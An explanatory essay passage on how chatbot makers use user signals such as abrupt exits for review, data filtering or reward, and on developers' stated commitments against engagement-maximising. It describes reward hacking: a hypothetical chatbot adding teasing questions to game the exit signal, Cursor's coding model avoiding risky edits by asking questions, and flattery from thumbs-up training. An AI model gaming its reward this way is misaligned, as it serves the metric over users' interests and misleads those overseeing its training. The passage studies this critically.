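How reliable a signal has to be depends on what the company does with it. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a day and fails in 1,000 of them. Users leave abruptly in 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes, so an abrupt exit triples the odds that the conversation failed. If the company flags all 2,400 conversations that end this way, only 600 of them (a quarter) will be failures.

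The company could have people read the flagged conversations. They would find 600 failures, compared with 240 in the same number of conversations picked at random. Each false alarm would take a few minutes of a reviewer's time and wouldn't affect the chatbot. According to Cunningham and colleagues, LinkedIn uses deliberate reports this way, to decide which posts its reviewers should see first. Reviewers would still miss the 400 failures that weren't followed by an abrupt exit, so they should also read some unflagged conversations. But chatbot users may not have agreed to let anyone read their conversations.

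The company could instead use the flag as a filter and leave flagged conversations out of its training data. This lowers the share of failures in the data from 10% to about 5%, but it also removes 1,800 good conversations, which aren't a random selection. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 successes were quick questions, like how many grams are in an ounce, and users left abruptly after half of those but after only 5% of the other successes. Quick questions then fall from 33% of the good examples to 21%, so the model is trained on fewer of the short, complete answers that let people leave. The company can limit this damage by filtering each kind of question separately.

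The third possibility is to use the flag as a reward and train the chatbot to make abrupt exits rarer. If the chatbot became perfect, the share of flagged conversations would fall from 24% to 20%, because people also leave abruptly after good answers. If it instead ended every answer with a teasing question that halved the number of abrupt exits, the share would fall to 12%, so the teasing questions would get three times as much reward as perfect answers. The errors of an alarm or a filter stay in proportion to the mistakes in the flags, but training on a reward can exploit those mistakes, as Cursor's coding model did by asking questions instead of making risky edits.

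| Use of the signal | What happens to a flagged conversation | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A person reads it | A few minutes of work |
| Filter | Engineers leave it out of the training data | A good example, and a lopsided dataset if the errors have a pattern |
| Reward | Training makes answers like it rarer | A change in how the chatbot treats everyone |

The boundaries aren't sharp. A filter becomes more like a reward if the company applies it round after round, as in the example of the drafts that spread a trick. Facebook's use of the X in ranking was close to a direct reward, yet it seems to have worked. This may be partly because Facebook's software could only choose among existing posts, and partly because users clicked the X deliberately. A silent exit from a chat calls for much more caution, because every sentence the chatbot writes can influence whether the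 user leaves.

### What developers say they do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It comes close to the test of reflective preference, since it accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism, so Claude isn't supposed to decide for the woman that she has spent long enough on the history of carpets.

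These are aims for how the model should behave, and according to the document, training may not achieve them. A company could hold them sincerely and still train on a signal that works against them, as OpenAI did with thumbs-ups in April 2025.

In its August 2025 statement, which put finishing a task above time spent, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback since an earlier update, but didn't explain how. It also wrote that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, with a message that had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". An engineer shouldn't count a click on the second as praise, because it is the only button for someone who wants to stop.

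The company repeated part of this commitment in January 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would carry ads. SpaceDaily reported that it promised to keep ads from influencing answers and to "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". By May it was planning to extend its ad trial to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT*, the Thai version of its page about the trial. Advertising makes the promise about time spent more important, because a service with ads usually earns more when people use it more.

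The promise doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI also tracks. Outsiders could judge such promises better if developers published which user signals they use in rewards and release decisions, and how much weight they give each one, as X has done for its feed.
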